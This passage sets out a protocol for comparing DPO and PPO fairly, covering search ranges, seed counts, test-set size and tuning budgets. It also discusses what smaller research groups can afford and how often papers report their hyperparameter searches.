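### A protocol for comparing two RLHF algorithms

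The following plan compares DPO with PPO on one base model and one dataset, using about 100 training runs.

1. Fix the final measure before starting, such as the win rate against the SFT model. Use the same measure and judge for tuning, with 500 prompts for choosing settings and a separate set for the final test.
2. Give each algorithm its own ranges, wide enough to include its authors' recommendations. For DPO, these could be learning rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ and β from 0.003 to 0.3. PPO also needs ranges for λ and the critic's learning rate. Draw 24 random configurations for each algorithm, using a logarithmic scale for learning rates and β.
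3. Check the edges. If an algorithm's three best configurations all lie in the same outer quarter of a range, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time, extend that range by half a factor of ten. Six draws in the new part keep the density the same when the old range spans a factor of 100. Give the other algorithm six more draws as well.
4. Retrain the three best configurations of each algorithm with three new seeds, and keep the one with the highest average.
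5. Train that configuration with ten more seeds and evaluate those models on the unused prompts. Report only these runs as the final score.
6. Publish every score, the ranges (including any that changed), and the expected best-of-k curve for each algorithm, against both trials and GPU-hours.

| Stage | Runs per algorithm | Runs for both |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 24 | 48 |
| One extension of the ranges | 6 | 12 |
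| Three finalists, three seeds each | 9 | 18 |
| Final configuration, ten seeds | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 98 |

The final test set should be large, because extra seeds do not remove the random error from the choice of prompts. Suppose random variation between training runs has a standard deviation of 2 points. By Wang's rule of thumb for shared questions, ten seeds per algorithm then give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 points with 1,000 prompts, or about 3.3 points with 4,000. More prompts usually cost much less than more training runs.

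The same number of trials can search one algorithm more thoroughly than another. By the earlier calculation, 30 trials have a 97% chance of finding a good DPO configuration if two hyperparameters matter, but only a 31% chance of finding a good PPO configuration if four do. If PPO loses while its curve is still rising, the result supports only the claim that PPO is worse after 30 trials, and PPO could still be better when both are fully tuned. Adding trials until both curves flatten would address that question but take more compute.

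Stopping weak runs early saves compute, but a study that does this can estimate the expected score only for larger tuning budgets. The expected score after one or two trials depends heavily on mediocre configurations, which the study never finishes running.

### What small groups can do

For small models, the plan's 98 runs often cost less than research groups might expect. If each run took about one GPU-hour, the average for Li's runs, the plan would cost around $300. At the rate of Spangher and colleagues' benchmark, it would take about 840 TPU-hours. Applying the plan to all seventeen algorithms and all three tasks in that benchmark would have required 2,499 runs, fewer than the 3,500 they ran. Groups that already run large comparisons could often fit the plan into their compute budgets by testing fewer algorithms.

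This tuning plan is too expensive for large models. If one run costs $10,000, the whole plan costs almost $1 million. Tuning on a smaller model instead is risky. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO settings that worked well for small models could be among the worst for larger ones. A comparison on a small model is still useful evidence of how the algorithms compare at that size.

A group with a limited budget can also spend more of it on the baseline. *Show Your Work* points out that if a model with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, giving the first model more tuning won't change the conclusion. A group could therefore try 30 configurations of DPO and five of its new method. Ten fresh runs of each algorithm's best configuration would bring the total to 55 runs. If the new method wins, readers can't attribute the result to an under-tuned baseline. A loss is less informative,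 because either the method or its smaller budget could be the cause.

Groups that can't do even this can make a narrower claim, such as "better at these published settings" or "better after five trials", and release all their scores so that others can add to them. Reporting how the search was done takes almost no extra work, but researchers have often left it out. *Show Your Work* checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, 10% gave the number of trials, and 8% gave the ranges searched.
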